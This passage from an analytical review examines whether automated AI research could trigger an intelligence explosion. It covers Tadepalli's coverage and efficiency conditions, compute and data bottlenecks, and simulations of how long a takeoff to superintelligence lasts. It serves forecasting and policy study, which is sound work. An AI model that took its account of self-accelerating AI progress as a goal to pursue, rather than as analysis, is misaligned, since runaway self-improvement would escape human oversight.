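where 0.39 is 1 − σ. With unrounded inputs, the result is 3.45. So each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough.

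With the other inputs unchanged, automation is fast enough to meet the condition if the time horizon doubles at least every 15 months or so. METR's figures imply a doubling every four months.

The result holds even if tasks substitute poorly for one another. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 would give a coverage return of 1.9, and a σ of zero would still give about 1.35. For coverage, a low σ is therefore a smaller problem than a low k or a slower horizon.

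### The efficiency return

The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The denominator is again the growth of research effort. The numerator is a weighted average of four estimates of how quickly AI's need for computing power falls at a given level of performance.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency return from this estimate alone |
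|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training efficiency that are equally large at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

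The estimate for running models gets the most weight because only it concerns the cost of automated labour. Training a model more cheaply does not by itself make it cheaper to run. However, Gundlach and colleagues inferred this estimate from the prices of a small group of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025. The other three estimates cover about a decade and measure computing power directly, but only for training.

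The outlier, 0.09, also comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They found that most of the progress in training between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The other changes gave a gain of only 2.6 times over the whole period. If chips are fixed and training runs stop growing, it is reasonable to worry that the scale-dependent gains would run out. But leaving this estimate out, while keeping the relative weights of the others, raises the efficiency return to 1.26.

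Changing the denominator, research effort, can instead lower the return. If research effort includes the computing power for experiments as well as staff, it grows by about 1.15 a year and the efficiency return is 0.8. Tadepalli counts only staff because the model is about AI replacing human labour. The choice of what to measure can therefore put the return above or below 1, even before accounting for measurement error.

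### What 49% means

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times, each from a range based on published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the coverage condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The efficiency return is lower than the coverage return in 80% of draws. But the median coverage return across the draws is 2.0, below the headline value of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their main values than above them.

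Whether both conditions hold depends most on the pace of efficiency progress. Knowing that pace exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. Both conditions hold in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49% is the share of draws in which the conditions hold, and Tadepalli rightly warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which took considerable judgement. For example, σ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.83, although no one has measured substitution between AI and human labour in research. Dropping the lowest estimate of efficiency growth would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to roughly 70%. A probability would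 also have to account for the chance that the equations are wrong, or that future AI research will not work like past research.

The finding that efficiency is usually the tighter limit is more robust, since it depends only on which return is lower. Tadepalli concludes from it that a government that wanted to prevent runaway progress could restrict improvements in efficiency, because further gains in coverage can't compensate for their absence. At the main estimates, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough, so a slight error in the data could also reverse the prediction of runaway progress.

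### Is human time a good scale of difficulty?

In a July 2026 note, researchers at METR call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop. Tadepalli's calculation uses assumptions about tasks instead of a direct measurement of that effect, so its result depends heavily on the time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method treats every doubling of the time a task takes humans as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to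 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. So some of the growth since 2023, the period on which Tadepalli's 1.93 is based, came from crossing this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason for caution about projecting the same pace forward. The coverage calculation leaves some room for a slowdown, since the coverage return would still be about 2.3 with METR's doubling time for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, which is 196 days.

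Errors in the human times seem to be a smaller problem. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used expert judgement to estimate them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that with such uncertainty the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Only the growth rate enters the coverage return, so these errors should have little effect on Tadepalli's result. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

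The choice of tasks has had a larger effect. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its original collection of tasks and 131 days with the expanded collection that Tadepalli uses. METR says that even the expanded collection has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do, which makes further growth harder to measure.

A more basic problem is that Tadepalli's formula assumes a sharp cutoff in task length, though two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If a system can do most eight-hour tasks but fails at a particular kind of ten-minute task, the formula still counts the ten-minute task as automated. With σ below 1, a few such exceptions could hold back the whole research process, and longer horizons would help only if they also removed the exceptions.

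### Fifteen long tasks

The estimate of k rests on little evidence. METR has measured how long people take on 96 of the tasks in the relevant part of its collection. Only 15 of these took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. It has no measured times for most of the tasks it expects to take a full working day or more.

The answer also depends on where the tail begins.

| Tasks used for the estimate | k | Remaining work automated by each doubling of the horizon |
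|---|---|---|
| Longer than 1 hour | 0.52 | 30% |
| Longer than 2 hours | 0.73 | 40% |
| Longer than 4 hours | 1.31 | 60% |

In a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same in every row. The steady increase in k may mean that the four-hour starting point is still too low, or that the longest tasks are missing. METR's research-engineering tasks have an eight-hour limit, whereas real research projects can last months. If such projects can't be broken into shorter tasks, k should be lower.

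The coverage condition would probably still hold if only k were lower. With k at 0.52, the coverage return is about 1.4, but it falls to 0.8 if σ is also set to Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3.

Tadepalli checks k against two other collections of tasks. Tasks from experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects give 1.87, but the programmers were asked for tasks of no more than two hours, so long ones are scarce. A set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations gives 1.34. That agreement is encouraging, although the tasks have little to do with AI research and the experts reported the times themselves.

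### Do benchmark tasks stand for research?

Even a perfect estimate of k would describe METR's tasks, not the work of an AI laboratory. The tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little need for outside context. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes some newer METR tests of messier work. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their performance on tasks with checkable answers continued to improve exponentially.

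This gap matters more for the coverage condition than any of the numbers above. If the horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling but people still have to supply the judgement, the human share stops shrinking at some level, and so the ceiling on research stops rising. If AI judgement lags by only a year or two, the human share keeps shrinking, but later. Two tests can't show which of these is happening.

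Anthropic's figures provide a rough check on the pace of automation. The share of its research that Claude led rose from about 1% to 26% in six months by Anthropic's dates, or five by Chan and colleagues' dates. The human share fell from 99% to 74%, so its natural logarithm fell at a rate of 0.6 to 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 1.31 × 1.93, or about 2.5, which would cut the human share to less than a tenth of its size within a year. Substituting Anthropic's slower rate, with all else unchanged, gives a coverage return between 0.8 and 1.

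Tadepalli's formula and Anthropic's estimates also differ on how much work is left to people. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. With a horizon of even eight hours, the formula implies that people would do only 30% of the work, far less than the 74% at Anthropic. Part of the difference is probably that companies take time to trust an AI system with a task it can already do. Half a year of one company's estimates is also too little to establish a trend, particularly one that started near zero. But the comparison suggests that coverage may be nearly as close to the threshold as efficiency.

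### What the two conditions leave out

Tadepalli's model is too cautious in how it treats superhuman ability. Coverage includes only tasks that people can do, so an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to be a main cause of an intelligence explosion.

The equations also assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, so meeting both conditions always leads to infinite technology at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this can't happen unless the time for one cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If each cycle includes a training run that can't get much shorter, progress could still be faster than exponential, but technology would not become infinite at any date.

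The most serious omission is experimental compute, which automated researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well labour can replace it. They find a σ of 2.58 when they count all research compute, which means more researchers could largely make up for a shortage, but a σ of roughly zero when they count only experiments at the scale of leading models. If the second estimate is right, a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still make little extra progress, because all its automated researchers would have to share a fixed number of large experiments.

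## Compute, experiments and data as limits on automated research

An AI company that could run a million automated researchers would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they try it on a small model, then on larger ones, and sometimes on one nearly as large as the company's best. Every test uses chips for hours or weeks, and running the automated researchers uses chips too. With a fixed number of chips, most of the automated researchers would spend their time waiting to run tests.

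### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. About $5 billion went on research and development, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about 10% of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on basic research, trial runs at various scales, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

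Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often, for example while someone fixes a failed run, so their share of the computation performed is smaller than their share of the spending.

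Companies' spending on experiments shows that they find them worth buying. But they may buy so many simply because chips are cheap compared with good researchers, so the spending doesn't show how much their research would slow down if the supply of experiments were fixed.

### How far researchers can replace compute

How much compute limits automated research again depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. When σ is below 1, Jones and Tonetti's formula for perfect machines implies that research effort cannot exceed (1 / compute's share of research costs)^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's level.

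| σ | Ceiling if compute is half of costs | Ceiling if compute is two thirds of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times today's effort | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |

Whitfill and Wu based their two conflicting estimates of σ on the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. How much more depends on σ:

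ln(compute per researcher) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the company then gives each researcher four times as much compute, σ is 2. If it gives each researcher only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

The data are 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Wages come from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices come from chip rental prices. Over these years compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used so much more of it per person that σ is estimated at 2.58, the higher of the two estimates.

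But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

experiments = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than a full training run an experiment can be while still predicting full-scale results. If a run a thousand times smaller is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

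The two versions disagree because they use the prices of different inputs. A unit of compute became cheaper, but a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Over the same period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. This is what one would expect if the right input is compute, which became cheaper, and it can replace labour. It is also what one would expect if the right input is frontier-scale experiments, which became more expensive, and labour can't replace them.

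Neither estimate deserves much trust. AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, so once the equation accounts for training compute, σ can be identified only from changes in headcount, and the headcounts include office and product staff. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the other estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. However, none of the alternative calculations puts the frontier-scale estimate of σ above 0.13.

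For the feedback loop, Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for each case. In the notation used earlier, and with the number of chips fixed, AI that fully replaces human researchers leads to explosive growth in the quality of algorithms if:

- σ is above 1 and λ > β, the familiar condition that r is above 1
- σ is exactly 1 and λ × (labour's share of research costs) > β
- σ is below 1 and β < 0

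When σ is 1 and labour's share is a third, r has to be above 3 for progress to explode. This is why Ho and Whitfill's baseline cuts their estimates of r by two thirds. When σ is below 1, a growing number of automated researchers eventually does no better than a research team of fixed size, and progress can explode only if each improvement is easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

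A σ below 1 can still allow a large one-time speed-up. If σ is 0.89 and compute makes up two thirds of costs, research effort could rise about 30-fold before reaching the ceiling. If σ is close to zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

### Getting more from the same chips

The most promising way around the limit is to raise x. At the assumed ratio, a company has enough research compute per final run for a third of one full-scale experiment, about 330 experiments at a thousandth of full scale, or about 3,300 at a ten-thousandth. A fixed x does not change the conditions above. But if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, x would keep rising, and the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

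Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Andrej Karpathy's agent needed about 35 attempts for each improvement it found. A researcher who could recognise the good ideas in advance would have needed only about a thirty-fifth as many tests. Better selection can only eliminate the failed tests, so further gains would have to come from finding better ideas.

More efficient inference lets each automated researcher run on less computing power, which frees chips for experiments. If running the researchers takes half of a company's research chips, cutting that share to almost nothing would only double the chips available for experiments. The company could instead run more researchers on the same chips, but that helps only if they have useful work to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test on a single task, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model.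 The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than progress from paying people.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply more generally that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as final training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version doesn't include this growth in experiments, because a better algorithm improves the efficiency of the largest runs and the experiments equally.

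Whether more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments depends on what the experiments are for. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient. A test that only needs a model with a certain ability, such as solving school mathematics problems, takes a tenth of the chips, so the company can run ten times as many. A test of whether an idea will improve the company's next large model still needs the same fraction of that model's compute, so the number of such tests doesn't change. AI research includes both kinds of test, and there is little public evidence on the proportions.

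### The length of a training run

Even with plenty of chips, research takes time, partly because an improvement to the main training process reaches the automated researchers only after their developer trains a new model with it. If each training run takes about three months, ten generations of models would take two and a half years, however fast the researchers work.

Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to ease this limit too, because a company can use them to shorten its runs. If each generation of algorithms is twice as efficient and each run is 20% shorter than the last, ten runs take just over 13 months, but effective compute per run grows 1.6-fold per generation instead of twofold. If the algorithms improved by less than a quarter per generation, shortening runs at that pace would make each new model slightly worse than the last, so runs can keep getting shorter only while algorithms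 improve quickly.

The usual research production function leaves out this waiting. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the value of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is. Suddenly adding many researchers therefore achieves much less than it does in the usual function. The alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate.

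### Algorithms that need scale

The replies so far assume that improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones, and that better algorithms remain useful when the largest runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against both assumptions.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 implies a 352-fold gain from switching to an early version of the Transformer. Correcting the balance between model size and amount of data gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two changes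 make up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, measured in logarithms.

One estimate of the total gain from all innovations between 2012 and 2023 is less than 100-fold for small training runs. An earlier estimate, based on published models, most of which were growing rapidly, was 22,000-fold.

The number 352 comes from a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than a leading model. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference between the designs by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

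Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to explain what this could mean for a feedback loop with fixed chips. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to get AI capabilities, C. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now help only as long as A is smaller than T.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capabilities if C = A · T | Capabilities if C = min(A, T) · T |
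|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed at 10, automated researchers could double capabilities from 50 to 100, but after that better algorithms would add nothing until the company had more chips. Past data would not reveal this limit in advance, because the two models make identical predictions while A stays below T.

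Reality is probably less extreme. Forethought's article on data, discussed below, considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, from Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 to 0.6, which the article accepts could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. Measured rates of progress are consistent with a halving. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach and colleagues' rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for leading models. On a log scale, the small-scale rate is 44% of the rate for leading models.

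Scale dependence also weakens the case for small experiments. Before the correction, developers balanced model size and data using a rule that was close to optimal at the small scales where researchers had tested it, so more small tests would have shown little reason to change it. An algorithm could even look worse than its rivals in small runs but be better in large ones, and a company with a fixed supply of chips might then discard its best idea.

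Cunningham and colleagues reply that growing compute may explain why researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale. Researchers had much more reason to look for methods that would suit next year's bigger training runs than for methods that made the best use of small runs. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers could start looking for methods that suit small runs.

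Automated researchers could plausibly make fast progress without more compute, and no historical data can rule this out, since compute for leading models has never stopped growing for long. But university researchers have always had small budgets, which gave them a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and progress at that scale was still much slower. Automated researchers would have to do considerably better than university researchers have.

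### Better data or better algorithms?

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency include the effect of better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of recent progress came from data and that calling it "algorithmic" misleads people about its causes. He finds few truly algorithmic changes that had a large effect. The main one is training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on having good problems.

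If he is right, past efficiency gains may be a poor guide to what automated researchers could do alone. A company can filter the internet for its best pages only once, and much of the other high-quality data comes from human experts.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim for pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while switching recipes over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

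Making both changes together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so combining improvements measured one at a time can badly overstate their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in their tests of separate innovations.

The result supports Millidge, but only for small models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit more from carefully selected text, whereas a large model can also learn from poorer material. Many changes to model design also don't show up as efficiency gains in small runs, because they are meant to stop large runs from breaking down. Patel and Han also didn't test data written by AI.

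Automated researchers might still be able to improve data. Patel and Han relay a point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements came from training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Automated researchers could do that too, if they had the compute.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the fullest case that a shortage of data would slow the loop without stopping it. AI can already build training environments and write worked examples. The difficulty comes once AI is better than the best human experts, because it then has no better human work to learn from. It would have to create better material itself, by thinking longer than usual about each example or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

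Current models understand the Transformer well because people have written many articles, tutorials and programs about it. If automated researchers replaced the Transformer, there would at first be no such material about its successor. The next generation of models might therefore be worse at AI research until AI had produced enough explanations and examples.

According to Forethought, neither difficulty stops progress from accelerating, because each one makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and each is still quicker than the one before.

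The argument depends on the delay staying at 50%. If it rose to 100% for the second improvement and 200% for the third, those improvements would take 16 and 19.2 months, and progress would slow. The delay could plausibly grow, because checking AI's work may get harder the further it goes beyond what any person understands. Forethought's point that problems can be easier to check than to solve is a good answer for mathematics and programming, but a weaker one for choosing research directions.

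Making data also takes compute. Generating data was already part of the 90% of OpenAI's research spending that did not go on final training runs. If an AI company used long machine reasoning instead of human experts to produce data, it would have fewer chips for experiments. AI might therefore solve the shortage of data but make the shortage of compute worse.

### Experiments on research itself

Researchers have now run small versions of two of the experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed. Patel and Han measured how much progress comes from data. Ho and Whitfill thought that a software intelligence explosion would look less likely if data accounted for most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs to test how the value of an algorithm changes with scale. Neither study came close to the scale of leading models, where the disagreement matters most.

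The remaining proposal, to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, would give the most direct evidence on σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this experiment among the evidence they wanted from AI companies, but warned that it is expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

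We can learn little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the effect of doubling the number of researchers. If labour and compute each make up half of costs and compute stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort 1.33-fold with σ at 0.5 and 1.46-fold with σ at 2, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundred times as many researchers would raise it 2-fold in the first case and 30-fold in the second, but no manager has experienced an increase that large.

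Cunningham and colleagues also suggest running the randomised experiment with AI agents instead of people, which avoids this problem. A company can give one project a hundred times as many agents as another without hiring anyone, and see how much further it gets with the same chips. The result would apply to agents rather than human researchers, but agents are what the feedback loop would multiply.

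## How long a takeoff lasts in simulations

People who agree that AI progress would accelerate can still disagree about whether AI would take six months or sixteen years to go from doing a fifth of all mental work to doing all of it. Forecasters estimate the duration by simulating chips, algorithms, spending and automation together in one model.

Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was the first detailed simulation of this kind. It extended a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Davidson added the feedback loop, in which more capable AI automates more tasks. This automation speeds up research on algorithms and chips and attracts investment. Better algorithms, better chips and more investment then make it possible to train more capable AI. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations,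 and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where readers can change the inputs.

Davidson measures a takeoff from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench doesn't. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. He thought AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

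### Distance and speed

The length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence points in different directions:

- Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2. If two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, it is about five factors of ten.
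- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Stretched to a brain ten times as large, this gives 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be only two factors of ten.
- Companies find it hard to automate just part of a job. AI that is useful enough to take over 20% of tasks may therefore be nearly good enough to take over the rest, which also suggests a small gap.
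- Some tasks may require training on projects that last months instead of seconds. In that case the gap is more than five factors of ten.

None of this is strong evidence. The brain comparison in particular treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another.

The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows. Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent.

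### One simulated year

A simplified example of one year, using Davidson's assumed growth rates, shows how the parts of the model fit together. At the start of the year, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. In his best-guess scenario, AI reaches this point when the largest training run uses the equivalent of 10³² arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and it can do every cognitive task at 10³⁶. AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might already be able to do 40% of AI research tasks.

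Once AI has automated 40% of research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other 60%, which raises research effort by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise it to (1/0.6)³, or about 4.6 times the original amount. The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds, so the tasks that AI hasn't automated limit research much less than they would with Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3.

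With people alone, algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.36 a year and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.26. Doubling research effort at first doubles both growth rates. Without automation, spending on the largest training run would also grow by a factor of 1.26 a year, because world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. If automation raises annual growth in world output from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run also grows about four percentage points faster.

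| | People alone | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | × 1.36 | × 1.86 |
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| Spending on the largest run | × 1.26 | × 1.31 |
| Effective compute | × 2.2 | × 3.9 |

If the remaining tasks are spread evenly along the gap, AI can do 32% of cognitive tasks by the end of the year, compared with 27% if people had worked alone. AI therefore does a larger share of research at the start of the next year.

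Crossing the whole gap would take about twelve years at the slower pace and nearly seven at the pace of the faster year. In the simulation, takeoff lasts about five years because the help from AI keeps growing.

The full model has several parts this example leaves out. Investment grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake up". New chip designs take time to reach production. Some tasks need physical equipment or, in software research, experimental compute, whether people or AI do them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would raise world output only about 6-fold and hardware progress about 100-fold.

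### What makes takeoff longer or shorter

Switching off AI's contribution more than doubles the length of takeoff:

| Version of the calculation | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Four factors of ten, crossed at 0.5 a year by human effort alone | 8 years |
| Full model, AI's contribution switched off | 12 years |
| Full model, AI's contribution switched on | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

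The last figure is lower than the one in the best-guess scenario for two reasons. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 factors of ten. In many runs, research is also much easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development considerably by the time it reaches the 20% mark.

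The size of the gap matters more than this. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases:

| Case | Gap, in factors of ten | Factors of ten crossed per year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

A company could cross a small gap mostly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, with little new research. This is the main reason some simulated takeoffs last less than a year.

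A longer takeoff can bring full automation sooner. If the effective compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between 20% and full automation means that AI needs less compute to reach 20%. It reaches that point earlier and has more time to help with research, so full automation also comes sooner.

In 80% of the runs, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own range is wider. He puts a 10% chance on less than about four months, mainly because AI could improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance on more than 20 years, because collecting data and deploying AI take time that the model doesn't include.

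In a 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried the interactive version. He found it easy to move the date of human-level AI but harder to find settings without an intelligence explosion. Such settings could, for example, assume that extra researchers working in parallel add almost nothing, or that bottlenecks are extremely tight. Alexander thought both assumptions would contradict what economists observe in ordinary industries, but added that 100 million AI researchers might meet bottlenecks that no ordinary industry has faced.

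The figure of 100 million comes from one of Davidson's examples. A four-month training run of 10³² operations needs hardware that performs about 10²⁵ operations a second. If an AI researcher needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million of them. Davidson supposes that by then, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years, 100 times as many as when he wrote. If the AI researchers could all work in parallel, they could do that work in about two weeks. This is the main reason he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically every cognitive task, less than a year after full automation.

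### Later models

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, keeps much of the structure of Davidson's model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both models divide research on software and chips into many tasks and use the brain to estimate how much compute full automation requires. GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034 with its median inputs. The AI Futures Project adds that neither model's developers claim it is good at describing what happens after full automation.

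Davidson and Houlden (2025) start at that point and hold the number of chips fixed. They use their median inputs, including the immediate eightfold speed-up, and a software ceiling 11 factors of ten away. Three years of progress at the earlier pace then take about four months, and six years take just over a year. With a constant eightfold speed-up, they would take four and a half months and nine months, respectively. At these values, nearly all of the time saved comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds little before diminishing returns slow progress.

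In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to being superintelligent during 2027. The group's December 2025 model uses several milestones. The first is an automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete.

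The model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste still helps because the company gets more out of each experiment. The developers therefore ask whether better taste alone could make each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. With median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, but doublings got quicker in 38% of the simulations.

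In simulations using inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. His three-year estimate is much higher than the model's result mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which could restart a takeoff that had stalled on software alone.

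Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to simulate training runs explicitly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). In their simulation, a better algorithm now helps only after the company has trained a model with it, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

| Model | Feedback loops | Weak links | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
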